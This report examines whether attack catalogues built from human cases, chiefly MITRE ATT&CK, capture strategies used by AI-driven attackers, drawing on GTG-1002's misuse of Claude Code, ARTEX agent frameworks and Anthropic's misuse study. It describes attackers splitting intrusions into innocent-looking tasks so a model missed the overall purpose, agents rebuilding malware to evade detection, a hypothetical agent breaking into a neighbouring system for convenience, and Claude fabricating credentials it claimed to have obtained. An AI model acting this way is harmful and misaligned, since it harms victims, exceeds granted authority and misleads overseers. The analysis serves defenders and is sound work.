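# Can taxonomies of human attacks capture new strategies by AI attackers?

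## How attack catalogues are built and what they claim

An attack catalogue is an organised list of attackers' methods, compiled mainly from recorded cases. Defenders use these catalogues to share a vocabulary, decide what to watch for, and test their defences against specific methods. The best-known catalogue in cybersecurity is ATT&CK, first released in 2015 by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. People who study online influence operations have built similar lists, and biosecurity has looser equivalents.

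Almost every entry in these catalogues comes from observing human attackers. Human intruders cost money, get tired, can attend to only a few targets at a time and may fear arrest. AI systems differ in most of these ways, and attackers have used them to run large parts of real intrusions since at least September 2025. A strategy that people seldom bother with could be practical for an AI system, and a catalogue of human cases might have no place for it. Judging whether that is so requires knowing how entries get into a catalogue.

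### Tactics, techniques and procedures

The design paper *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018; revised by MITRE in 2020) sorts attackers' behaviour into three levels. A tactic is what the attacker wants at one stage of the attack. A technique is a general way of getting it. A procedure is the specific way one attacker carried out a technique.

When a child does not want to go to bed, the tactic is to delay lights-out and the technique is to ask for things. The procedure is what the child did on Tuesday, which was to ask for a glass of water and then another. If all the parents on a street pooled their notes and listed the general methods under the aims they serve, they would have a catalogue like ATT&CK.

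MITRE's catalogue is a table with a column for each tactic, such as Initial Access (getting in), Persistence (staying in after a restart or a changed password) and Exfiltration (taking data out). Many techniques have sub-techniques. The first public version had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. By October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the part for company networks had 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, with separate tables for phones and industrial control systems.

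Strom and colleagues chose a middle level of detail so that defenders could match a behaviour to a countermeasure. Broader models name only the phases of an attack, and databases of software flaws list individual weaknesses with little about who would use them or why. At the middle level, two attacks can share an entry when defenders would handle them the same way, even if the attackers planned them very differently.

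### From an incident to an entry

An entry starts when somebody notices an intrusion and publishes an account of it. MITRE's staff then find the account, or an outsider submits it. A member of the project said on Tripwire's *Podcast Episode 9* that a team reads new public reports to find such accounts. There was little public reporting on cloud intrusions at the time, so for those the team relied on talking to people who could see what was happening.

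When a behaviour looks new, reviewers can add a technique, add a sub-technique, or widen an existing entry to include it. The choice depends largely on whether defenders would have to detect or prevent the behaviour differently. Strom and colleagues give the example of SQL injection, in which a badly built website passes a visitor's text to its database as an instruction. Although SQL injection is very common, they put it in an existing entry on exploiting internet-facing software instead of making it a separate technique, because defenders detect and prevent its variants in much the same way.

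An attack can take months to reach a catalogue. In September 2025 a probably Chinese espionage group, GTG-1002, used Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic published its account, *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, on 13 November. MITRE retrieved that account on 20 April 2026, according to the reference list kept by its research centre, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense. The finished entry appeared in the release that MITRE's *Updates* (2026) date to 28 April. The process took about seven months, even though the company supplying the attackers' tool detected the misuse itself and chose to publish. If a group ran a downloaded model on its own machines, there would be no supplier in a position to detect and report the misuse.

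The rule on evidence has tightened. The design paper drew mostly on publicly reported incidents but let reviewers accept techniques from friendly testers' published research if real attackers seemed likely to adopt them. MITRE's *Contribute* page now excludes hypothetical techniques, proofs of concept that exist only in a laboratory, and anything seen only in a red-team exercise (a rehearsed attack by testers the defender has invited).

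The restriction is reasonable because defenders have limited time, and Strom and colleagues wanted to spare them theoretical techniques "unlikely to be seen due to difficulty of use or low utility". But difficulty depends on the attacker. If a technique is missing from the catalogue because people find it laborious, its absence is weak evidence about what an AI system would do.

### What the reports leave out

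MITRE acknowledges gaps in its material. Strom and colleagues write that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. In *Mapping to ATT&CK from Narrative Reports*, a MITRE training course for analysts, Pennington (2020) writes that 92% of the reports behind the technique examples for ATT&CK's named attacker groups came from security vendors, 5% from the press and 3% from governments. Pennington adds that "not all possible techniques are documented, nor will they ever be".

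Pennington names several biases in the sources. Visibility bias arises because a vendor's sensors pick up only part of the activity. Availability bias arises because each vendor reports the behaviour its own customers and incident teams see repeatedly, and analysts recognise the techniques they already know. Victim bias arises because some victims attract more interest or talk more openly than others. Novelty bias arises because a new group or an unusual method makes better marketing than another use of an ordinary one.

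Novelty bias should help catalogues capture AI-run attacks, since vendors want to publish stories about intrusions run by a language model. Visibility bias probably hurts more than novelty bias helps. A victim's logs show what happened on the network but seldom whether a person or a program decided on it, so an AI-run attack can enter the record as an ordinary one.

In *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025) measured some of the gaps. They compared the April 2024 version of ATT&CK with Malpedia, a larger open index of malicious software and the groups that use it. ATT&CK drew on 930 links to threat reports and described 152 groups, while Malpedia drew on 15,699 links and described 800 groups. Reports also clustered on famous groups. The Lazarus Group had 92 techniques listed, while half of all groups had 14 or fewer.

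The ratio of links overstates what ATT&CK is missing, because Malpedia aims to include every family of malicious software and does not catalogue techniques. Many of its extra reports may describe behaviour that ATT&CK already contains. Of the 839 techniques and sub-techniques, 388 (46.3%) had no link to any named group, but MITRE accepts evidence from unattributed attacks, so these techniques may still have been observed. When Saha and colleagues went back to ATT&CK's own source reports, they extracted more technique identifiers than MITRE had recorded from them. MITRE's records therefore leave out some behaviour that had already been published, which they attribute to the manual reading process.

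None of these comparisons can include attacks that nobody detected. *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (2024), a statistical study of ATT&CK's data, lists this limitation. The data contain only techniques that experts identified and reported, and the attackers may have used others.

### Attacks on AI and attacks by AI

MITRE's companion catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting a model's training data or stealing the model, so it is mostly not the place to look for attacks by AI. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the equivalent of ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. In the July 2026 ATLAS data (MITRE, 2026), Initial Access means getting into an AI system, and Defense Evasion means escaping security software that uses AI. The attacks by AI that concern this report may target a hospital's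 ordinary file server, so ATT&CK is the relevant catalogue for them, and it contains the GTG-1002 entry.

ATLAS has a looser rule of evidence than ATT&CK. According to a MITRE fact sheet, it is based on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams. Since September 2025, every technique has carried one of three grades, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research setting, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "Realized" means a real attacker has used it. ATLAS also has monthly releases, while ATT&CK has one roughly every six months. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) count more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one recent project.

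Under these two rules, an attack carried out by a chatbot generally fits in neither catalogue if it has worked only in a laboratory. ATT&CK excludes attacks that have worked only in a laboratory. ATLAS can include them, but it generally covers attacks on chatbots rather than attacks by them.

AI attackers come in two kinds. An AI-enabled attacker is a person or group that uses AI to carry out an attack. An autonomous AI attacker is an AI system that takes harmful actions no person told it to take. For example, someone might ask an agent to repair a slow database, and the agent might break into a neighbouring system because the repair is easier from there.

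The AI's share of the work is a poor guide to which kind of attacker is involved. In the GTG-1002 case, MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* describes agents working "with minimal human involvement". Yet human operators divided the attack into tasks, and they reviewed and approved a summary of the collected data before it left the network. Anthropic's heading for this arrangement is "AI-driven autonomous operations with human supervision". GTG-1002 was still an AI-enabled attacker, because people had ordered the attack.

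ATT&CK suits AI-enabled attackers better than it suits an organisation's own AI agents. Strom and colleagues limit it to external adversaries, and an agent that the organisation installed and gave valid credentials and a job is not external. MITRE could still record such an agent's individual actions, but somebody would first have to decide that the agent was an adversary.

### Influence operations and biology

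Influence operations are organised, usually covert attempts to sway what a public believes or does. The closest counterpart to ATT&CK for these operations is DISARM, an open catalogue that keeps ATT&CK's layout of tactics and techniques. It was developed from AMITT, a model of misinformation campaigns that Strom and colleagues cite as a use of their method outside computer networks. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has a separate scheme, the Online Operations Kill Chain. A kill chain is a sequence of stages that an attacker must get through, and Meta's runs from acquiring accounts and other assets to surviving a takedown. Both schemes are based largely on operations that investigators caught.

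Biosecurity has no attack catalogue of comparable standing. Governments keep lists of agents, meaning the pathogens and toxins whose possession or export they restrict, but these lists don't describe how anyone would try to get or use them. Companies that make DNA to order compare customers' requests with known sequences of concern. Historians and investigators have described how attackers behaved in a small number of past cases, such as the anthrax letters of 2001 in the United States, but there are far too few of these accounts to fill a table like MITRE's.

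### Four degrees of novelty

The claim that AI attackers will do something new can mean four different things, and the bedtime catalogue is enough to show how they differ.

When a child asks for warm milk instead of water, the request is a new procedure within the existing category "asking for things". Attackers produce new procedures all the time, and Strom and colleagues accept that defenders often cannot know them in advance.

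Next the child sets the clock back. The aim is the same, but a parent who had learned to refuse requests now needs a different countermeasure. This is a new technique, and it would have its own entry or sub-entry in ATT&CK.

Then the child recruits a sister, and the two take turns so that the parent never finishes with one before the other calls. This is a new combination of requests that are already on the list, and the timing wears the parent down. The attacker has changed the orchestration, which is how it chooses, orders and adapts the steps.

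The GTG-1002 entry shows why a catalogue can have trouble capturing new strategies by AI attackers. It lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques. Intruders used most of them, such as scanning for weak points and creating accounts, long before language models existed. The table is sorted alphabetically by technique name, so it doesn't show the order or pace of the attack. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an Anthropic study that maps real attacks onto ATT&CK, questions whether the breadth of an attacker's techniques is a good measure of risk at all.

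Finally, the child goes to bed without protest and gets up at four in the morning. The parents' list has no heading for this because it covers only ways to delay bedtime. A kind of behaviour that has no entry and doesn't naturally fit under any existing heading is a new category. It is an unseen category until somebody records it.

ATT&CK has had at least one such gap. Its early tactics suited attackers who steal information, but ransomware and disk-wiping attacks aim to disrupt or destroy. MITRE added the Impact tactic for them in 2019, four years after the first public release. The precedent is imperfect because these attacks were already visible and the designers had built the table around theft. New tactics are rare, and some, like the pair that replaced Defense Evasion in April 2026, only divide an old one. Strom and colleagues expect tactics to stay fairly stable because adversaries'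 goals are unlikely to change. That is a reasonable assumption about spies and criminals, but there has been little chance to test it on autonomous AI attackers.

### Coverage claims

A coverage claim is a statement that a defence, test or safety argument addresses some share of the threats. In cybersecurity, this usually means a share of the techniques in ATT&CK. Security Boulevard's *What Does MITRE ATT&CK Coverage Really Mean* (2026) defines coverage as how well a security programme can detect, prevent or validate those techniques, and warns against reducing it to a percentage of boxes ticked.

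Several groups rely on these claims. Strom and colleagues mention defenders who count the techniques they can detect, testers who plan exercises, and managers who compare products before buying them. An AI developer makes the same kind of claim when it argues that a model is safe to release because the tests included the main routes to a cyberattack.

Even a single technique is hard to cover. Strom and colleagues give the example of an intruder looking up a computer's network settings. Support staff do this every day, so an alert each time would overwhelm analysts, and logging it may be enough. But the settings can be looked up in several ways, and a defender who logs only one has covered one procedure rather than the whole technique. Strom and colleagues say that anyone who claims coverage should be able to explain which procedures they mean. They consider it unrealistic to cover every technique,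 or even every procedure within one, and they never offered ATT&CK as a checklist.

The percentages also depend on a list that changes between releases. Suppose a company can detect 180 of the 227 techniques for company networks, or 79%. If the next release adds 20 techniques that the company cannot detect, its score falls to 73% even though its defenses are the same. Attackers may have been using those 20 techniques for months while the score was still 79%. Techniques that nobody has reported do not lower the score.

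## The view that AI repeats known attacks faster

Gaps in a catalogue matter much less if AI attackers stick to methods that people already use. The US and British agencies that help victims of intrusions think AI attackers mostly do, and officials repeated this view during a wave of AI-assisted attacks in the autumn of 2026.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government networks, states this view most plainly. Its alert of 30 November 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, concerns programs that let a language model run several stages of an intrusion. CISA writes that these frameworks "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" of attackers, or the vulnerabilities they target. It says they change the speed and scale of attacks. By the time of the alert, CISA had responded to numerous incidents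 in federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure.

Six days earlier, three officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had published a similar judgement in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that they had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but they wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". They added that the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get, and that good practice would prevent nearly everything the agency had seen. Yet they credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability". Both claims can be true if the frameworks let attackers do more of the same things.

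Before these attacks, an assessment by Britain's NCSC predicted that the threat up to 2025 would come from "evolution and enhancement of existing tactics, techniques and procedures". On 3 November 2026 the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that risk was rising "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". He blamed flaws that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find at scale, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The November statements carry more weight than the earlier forecast because they describe real cases.

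### What responders found

Many of the autumn's reports concern ARTEX, a framework that a pseudonymous developer published in July 2026 for authorised security testing. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), by the network company Cisco's threat research group, Talos, explains how it works. An operator supplies a target and an objective. A planning agent splits the objective into tasks, worker agents carry them out with security tools, and the framework records their findings in a shared graph. Within weeks, criminals and intruders pursuing specific targets were using it. Talos saw attackers use several such frameworks to automate the whole attack with free tools and existing online services.

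One can check CISA's claim by looking for the agents' actions in ATT&CK. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) compares observed activity with existing ATT&CK techniques for each stage of an intrusion. In one case, agents looked up more than 110,000 entries in a victim's directory of users and machines. Few people would have the patience for that, but ATT&CK already has a technique for looking up accounts. Guru and colleagues at Anthropic likewise mapped the AI-enabled attacks they studied to ATT&CK.

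The FBI's table is good evidence that the catalogue has relevant entries for every stage the table lists. It is weaker evidence that the catalogue is complete, because the analysts matched groups of activities to groups of techniques and could choose only from existing techniques. The table also has no column for the agents' pace or for how they chose between routes.

In *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group and incident responders at Mandiant, a Google company, offer guidance against a "new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions". The new element in that phrase is speed, which CISA also reports, so the two accounts are consistent. A later Google finding concerns more than speed. According to Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, one framework turned software flaws into usable attacks on its own. But ATT&CK lists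 exploiting a flaw as a technique, whether a person or an AI worked out how to do it.

Italy's national cybersecurity agency described a campaign that is a harder test of CISA's wording. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that the attackers ran six agents, one to coordinate and five to do the work. The agents compromised large numbers of systems within hours, without human help, and sometimes wrote malicious code during the attack to evade security tools. Code written for one victim is a new procedure in ATT&CK's sense. CISA's sentence is therefore too strong if it means that procedures stay the same, but it remains plausible for tactics and techniques, which ATT&CK mainly organises.

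Some evidence comes from security evaluations, where no criminal was choosing the method. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during these evaluations. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. This is what we would expect if AI repeats known attacks, since an AI system has little reason to invent a method while an exposed password still works.

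### Why defenders want stable categories

A defence against a behaviour works whether a person or an AI agent performs it. If a company requires a physical security key as well as a password, neither can log in with a stolen password alone, and the company doesn't need to know which one tried. The FBI reports that agents in the ARTEX intrusions tried several established techniques for moving from one machine to more important ones, but security software on the machines blocked them.

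Stable categories also let defenders keep using what they have learned. They can compare this year's incidents with last year's, and a hospital can act on a bank's report of an attack. If MITRE kept a separate list for attacks by AI, much of it would repeat the existing list, and defenders would often have to choose between the two before they knew whether a person or an AI was attacking them.

Exaggerating the novelty of AI attacks could also do harm. A company that believes it faces an entirely new kind of attack may look for a special AI defence and leave an old server unpatched. CISA instead recommends familiar measures, such as exposing fewer systems to the internet, patching promptly, giving each account only the permissions it needs and dividing networks into separate parts. It considers defence in depth, which means layering protections so that others still work if one fails, even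 more important than before.

This argument is much stronger for defences that prevent a behaviour than for those that detect it and wait for somebody to react. A security key works as well against a thousand attempts a minute as against one, but a company that detects a technique can still lose its data if the attacker finishes before anyone responds. Some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to the FBI, and Cisco Talos warns that people may be unable to identify, assess and stop such attacks in time.

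The claim about vulnerabilities may also become outdated sooner than the claim about techniques. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026), a roundup of research from around the Black Hat security conference, supports the general view by reporting that phishing, stolen credentials and badly configured systems remained central risks. But it also covers NOVA, a research system from the security company Palo Alto Networks. In two months, NOVA examined 3,915 open-source projects and confirmed 14,090 flaws, 99.4% of them previously unreported. An attacker with a comparable system would not have to rely on familiar weaknesses. The attacks could still fall under the existing ATT&CK entry for exploiting internet-facing software, but companies would not yet have patches to install.

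### More paths through a network

Immediately after its claim about techniques, CISA concedes in the alert that the frameworks increase both the number of organisations targeted and "the variety of attack paths pursued". An attack path is the chain of systems and weaknesses an intruder follows from the point of entry to the goal. A path can be new even if it uses only known techniques.

Many of the extra paths start in systems that get little attention. The FBI found ARTEX especially good at attacking supplier portals, employee applications and ageing services that receive less security work than a company's main products. According to Martin, the NCSC officials say the frameworks search exhaustively, learn quickly from failures and cost little to run.

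Suppose a company has 500 systems facing the internet, and one still has its factory password. An intruder with time to try 20 systems at random has a 4% chance of finding it, while an agent that tries all 500 is certain to find it. Both use the same technique and would look identical in ATT&CK, but the agent's exhaustive search leads to a break-in that the intruder probably would not have managed.

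Trent (2026), in *ARTEX at Scale*, summarises a report by the security company CrowdStrike on a campaign of this kind. An operator from a China-linked group directed ARTEX agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, starting on 17 October. The agents shared information and changed path when blocked. In one intrusion, planning alone used roughly 1.4 billion tokens (the fragments of text a model processes). A defender who read only the list of techniques from that intrusion would learn almost nothing about the planning.

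### What responders cannot see

Responders can describe only the attacks that somebody detected. This matters most for the finding that the frameworks are noisy, meaning that their activity is conspicuous. Suppose that out of 100 intrusions, 80 are noisy and 20 are quiet. If defenders catch 90% of the noisy ones and 10% of the quiet ones, they will see 72 noisy intrusions and 2 quiet ones. They would conclude that 97% of intrusions are noisy, when the true figure is 80%.

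The frameworks in use this autumn are probably noisy in general, since the FBI and the NCSC both describe them that way and agents that try everything are bound to leave traces. But Martin reports that the NCSC officials warn this "may not always be the case if future frameworks prioritise stealth". In an early sign of caution, the agents in the CrowdStrike case deliberately avoided machines with monitoring software, according to Trent. Investigators still found out about that campaign, so it provides little evidence of how often such caution succeeds.

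The detected cases are also a narrow sample of what AI could do. ARTEX and its rivals give a model existing security tools, so they tend to produce the techniques those tools perform. The models are also often of modest capability. The FBI reports that the DeepSeek Flash family dominated on the attacker-controlled ARTEX installations that analysts examined, partly because it is cheap. A group that built a private framework around a stronger model would be harder to recognise and might be missing from the sample.

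Outsiders can't easily judge the size of the sample either, because CISA declined to say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). The record is also short, since the earliest malicious use of ARTEX that the FBI mentions dates from August 2026. The agencies are in a good position to describe what most attackers did in those few months, but they have much less basis for predicting what attackers will do with better models.

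### The NCSC's December post

On 1 December, a week after its November post, the NCSC published a more alarmed one, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released a test result the same day. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. Its newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security than its first company-network range and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both of those OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke in on every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

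*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before on its ranges.

This result qualifies the November position. Zero Energy follows many good security practices, so it is harder to assume that good practice will keep preventing nearly all attacks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the NCSC calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". The agency now thinks any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, and it wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours.

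However, the agency did not withdraw its earlier advice. According to KBY Technologies, it acknowledges that its recommendations are not new and expects that defenders could probably detect such attacks. It also cautions against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The range had no security team to respond, no cloud systems and no real users, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended.

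The two posts mostly describe different attackers. The NCSC's November post is about intruders who run public frameworks on cheap models, and its December post is about the best available models without their safeguards. The NCSC expects openly downloadable models to reach a comparable level during 2027, so this difference may not last long.

The AISI result weakens the inference from the ARTEX cases to future attacks, because a model that can build its own tools has less need to repeat the techniques that existing tools perform. However, the result is not evidence of a strategy that people never use, since skilled human security researchers routinely form hypotheses and build tools.

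## The view that catalogues miss how attacks are coordinated

A list of known techniques may leave out what makes some attacks dangerous, even if CISA is right that attackers who use AI stick to those techniques. Guru and colleagues argue this in their June 2026 study of people who misused Anthropic's model, Claude. They could match every step they observed to an ATT&CK entry, but they found no entry for the way an AI agent joined the steps together, which they consider the most dangerous feature of the worst attack.

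### What Anthropic counted

The study covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only accounts that left enough detail for analysts to identify techniques. For each account, Guru and colleagues summarised the activity, picked out the techniques and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 of that version's tactics for company networks.

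An observation means somebody used Claude for a technique, either to write code for it or to carry it out. The data therefore show what attackers wanted AI help with, which may be only part of what they did. Someone who wrote malware with Claude and then broke into a company without AI help would appear only as a malware developer.

Most attackers used Claude for preparation, with 560 of the 832 (67%) using it to develop malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one compromised machine to others on the same network. The median attacker used Claude for 16 techniques, and the median was the same in both halves of the year.

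### The risk score

Guru and colleagues also gave each actor an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three inputs.

| Input | Maximum points | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | 35 | Clear intent, technical skill, intelligence about the actor, and efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could enable the requested harm, and how risky the interface is |
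| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

The name "vulnerability" is confusing here because it refers to the AI's contribution, not to a weakness in the victim's network. Agentic programming tools and direct connections from other software to the model score highest on the interface part because they can automate actions.

Traditional risk formulas multiply their inputs, so a zero anywhere makes the total zero. Suppose someone with obvious criminal intent gets Claude to write working malware, and scores 30 for threat and 30 for vulnerability. If investigators know of no victim and no likely consequences, the impact score is 0. Multiplying the three scores gives 0, while adding them gives 60. Guru and colleagues chose addition to notice such a person before there is a victim. The score therefore measures how concerning a case of misuse is, and they say it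 does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

The number of techniques an actor used was only weakly related to its risk score. The correlation was 0.27, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so the number of techniques accounts for only about 7% of the variation in risk scores (0.27 squared). It was also a poor indicator of skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a short summary of the study, reports that the least-skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

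Which techniques an actor used was more informative. The 54 actors who used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all actors. ATT&CK has a column for lateral movement, so the catalogue does contain some of what distinguishes riskier attackers.

Guru and colleagues expect this marker to fade as more attackers use AI inside the networks they break into. The share of actors they scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers also used Claude more for finding accounts inside a network and less for phishing. If most attackers eventually use AI for these later stages, defenders will need another way to tell which attackers are most dangerous. Guru and colleagues think the new marker will be the software attackers build around a model to connect the stages.

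### GTG-1002 and the missing entry

Their main example is the espionage group GTG-1002, which received the maximum score of 100. Yet it used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, which was comparable to dozens of medium-risk actors, and several low-risk actors used more than 30. (MITRE's entry for the campaign lists 26. Anthropic had its own records of the attack, which may explain the difference.)

The group's tools were mostly ordinary too. Anthropic found that it relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. The group itself built a framework that connected these tools to Claude. The framework divided the work among several agents, tracked progress and used their findings to decide what to request next. Anthropic writes that this development "focused on integration rather than novel capabilities".

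The framework saved a lot of human labour. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations a second. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage. The midpoints of those ranges are 150 minutes of AI work and six minutes of human work, a ratio of 25 to 1.

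Dividing the attack into tasks also concealed it, because each task looked legitimate on its own. Claude performed parts of the attack without identifying the purpose of the whole, and this continued until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. This is good evidence that examining only the individual steps can miss something important.

On this view, ATT&CK lists the individual steps of an AI attack but not how they are coordinated. Guru and colleagues name three behaviours that had no identifier in version 18: orchestrating a whole attack autonomously, deciding in real time where to go next, and carrying out actions under an AI's direction with no human intervention. MITRE had replaced that version by the time the study appeared, and has since added more techniques that involve AI.

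MITRE's entry for the campaign illustrates the problem. It records the group's access to Claude Code under "Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence", next to the sub-technique for obtaining ordinary hacking tools. The summary describes how operators automated the attack with agents, and a note about the group's servers says they helped coordinate several tools at once. People who read the page will learn about this orchestration, but it won't show up when a program compares campaigns by their technique numbers.

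GTG-1002 doesn't demonstrate everything that Guru and colleagues want to record. People still chose the targets and approved the main escalations. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work. Anthropic considered these fabrications an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### What Verizon found in the same data

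Anthropic shared 11 months of its data with the telecommunications company Verizon, which publishes the annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR). The *2026 DBIR* (2026) covers 793 of the actors and gives a similar median of about 15 techniques per actor. In extreme cases, actors had sought help with 40 or 50.

Verizon's team wanted to know whether attackers were using AI for rare techniques. MITRE lists known malicious programs and hacking tools and the techniques each one uses, so the team counted how many of them used each technique in Anthropic's data. The median technique was used by 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the techniques observed were rare, which the team defined as used by at most one known program or tool. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect".

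This supports CISA's view, but it could not have revealed a technique missing from ATT&CK because, as Verizon points out, Anthropic had already sorted the activity into ATT&CK's categories. "Rare" therefore refers only to techniques already in the catalogue.

Verizon also agrees with Anthropic about what is new. It describes the more novel cases as those in which attackers chained several stages together or let an agent make decisions about targets. This is consistent with its finding about rare techniques, because attackers can chain familiar techniques in new ways.

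### Testing the evidence

Guru and colleagues cannot use the score of 100 as independent proof that the catalogue misses a danger, because they built part of that danger into the score. Up to 35 points come from the model's contribution and the interface, so an attacker who gives an AI agent much of the work will tend to score highly on that part.

The total also doesn't show that orchestration explains the gap between GTG-1002 and other actors. The group scored 100 by getting full marks on all three inputs, and 65 of those points came from threat and impact. A state-sponsored group that breaks into government agencies would score well on both even if people did all the coordinating. Suppose a criminal with the same 30 techniques scores 15 for threat, 25 for vulnerability and 10 for impact. GTG-1002 would be 50 points ahead, but only 10 of those points would come from the AI's contribution.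 Orchestration may have helped the group earn some of the other 40, for example by letting it attack more victims, but the score can't separate that effect from the group's intent and choice of targets.

Guru and colleagues checked for one kind of circularity. Claude had graded the actors' technical skill, which counts towards the threat input. When they removed skill from the score, the six highest actors stayed in the same order and the ranking of all 832 barely changed, so the skill grades did not produce the result. This check does not cover the points for the model's contribution.

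A more convincing test would compare orchestration with a separately measured outcome, such as the number of organisations breached. GTG-1002 had mixed results by that measure. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions among roughly 30 targets, although the victims included major technology companies and government agencies.

Verizon also reports that less than 1% of the 793 actors were rated high or critical, which means seven people or groups at most. (Verizon describes the inputs to Anthropic's rating slightly differently, so it may have used an earlier version.) The correlation of 0.27 therefore describes hundreds of mostly low- and medium-risk actors. The argument that orchestration sets the most dangerous actors apart depends on a few cases, and the study describes only GTG-1002 in detail.

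Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the rise from 33% to 56% may also reflect Anthropic getting better at detecting serious misuse. In the first half of the year there were about 50 riskier accounts for every 100 low-risk ones, and in the second half there were about 128. If the true mix of attackers had stayed the same, Anthropic's chance of catching a riskier account, relative to a low-risk one, would have had to rise to about two and a half times its earlier level. Better detection could easily explain part of the increase, but the improvement would have to be very large to explain all of it.

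All these figures come from Anthropic's users, so they leave out people who ran downloaded models or used another company's, and anyone Anthropic failed to catch. The techniques people ask Claude for can also differ from the ones that work. Phishing made up 44% of the techniques for getting into a network in Anthropic's data, yet in Verizon's separate records of real incidents, phishing's share of break-ins has barely changed in several years.

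Attacks that Anthropic investigated later support the argument better. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, most of which used AI to carry out or orchestrate attacks. In one, a Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild any that was detected. ATT&CK has entries for developing malware and for disguising it, but the danger came from repeating the two automatically, because a new detection then slowed the group down less than it once would have. This is clear without a risk score. However, Anthropic selected these cases as the most notable it had found, so they do not show how common orchestration is.

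The same investigation also weakens Anthropic's claim in June that the software around the model is a "more durable differentiator" of high-risk attackers than the techniques they use. By September, Anthropic was reporting that GTG-1002's way of operating had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, and that anyone could download similar software. If almost every attacker uses an agent to coordinate an attack, orchestration will still help explain how attacks work, but it will no longer show which attackers are the most dangerous.

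### Whether orchestration is a technique

A good reply on ATT&CK's behalf is that orchestration is a capability of the attacker rather than a technique, because it serves every stage of an attack and a technique serves only one. MITRE already treats AI as something an attacker obtains. Its description, in a copy hosted by the security firm Glexia, compares using a public language model to "outsourcing or automating certain tasks to the tool". According to Hermes Codex's *CTI Analysis*, MITRE holds that AI changes the scale and tools of an attack but not the attacker's goals.

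Human attackers also coordinate their work. A ransomware gang with a capable manager and three shifts of staff is more dangerous than a disorganised one, but ATT&CK does not list good management as a technique. If MITRE added an "orchestration" technique, it would apply to almost every competent intrusion and would barely help defenders know what to look for.

This reply is a good argument against adding a new technique, but Guru and colleagues propose "cross-cutting categories" that describe how an attacker links several techniques together. MITRE could attach such a category to a whole campaign without changing the existing techniques. Its written summaries already contain much of this information, so the change would mainly make it easier to search and compare.

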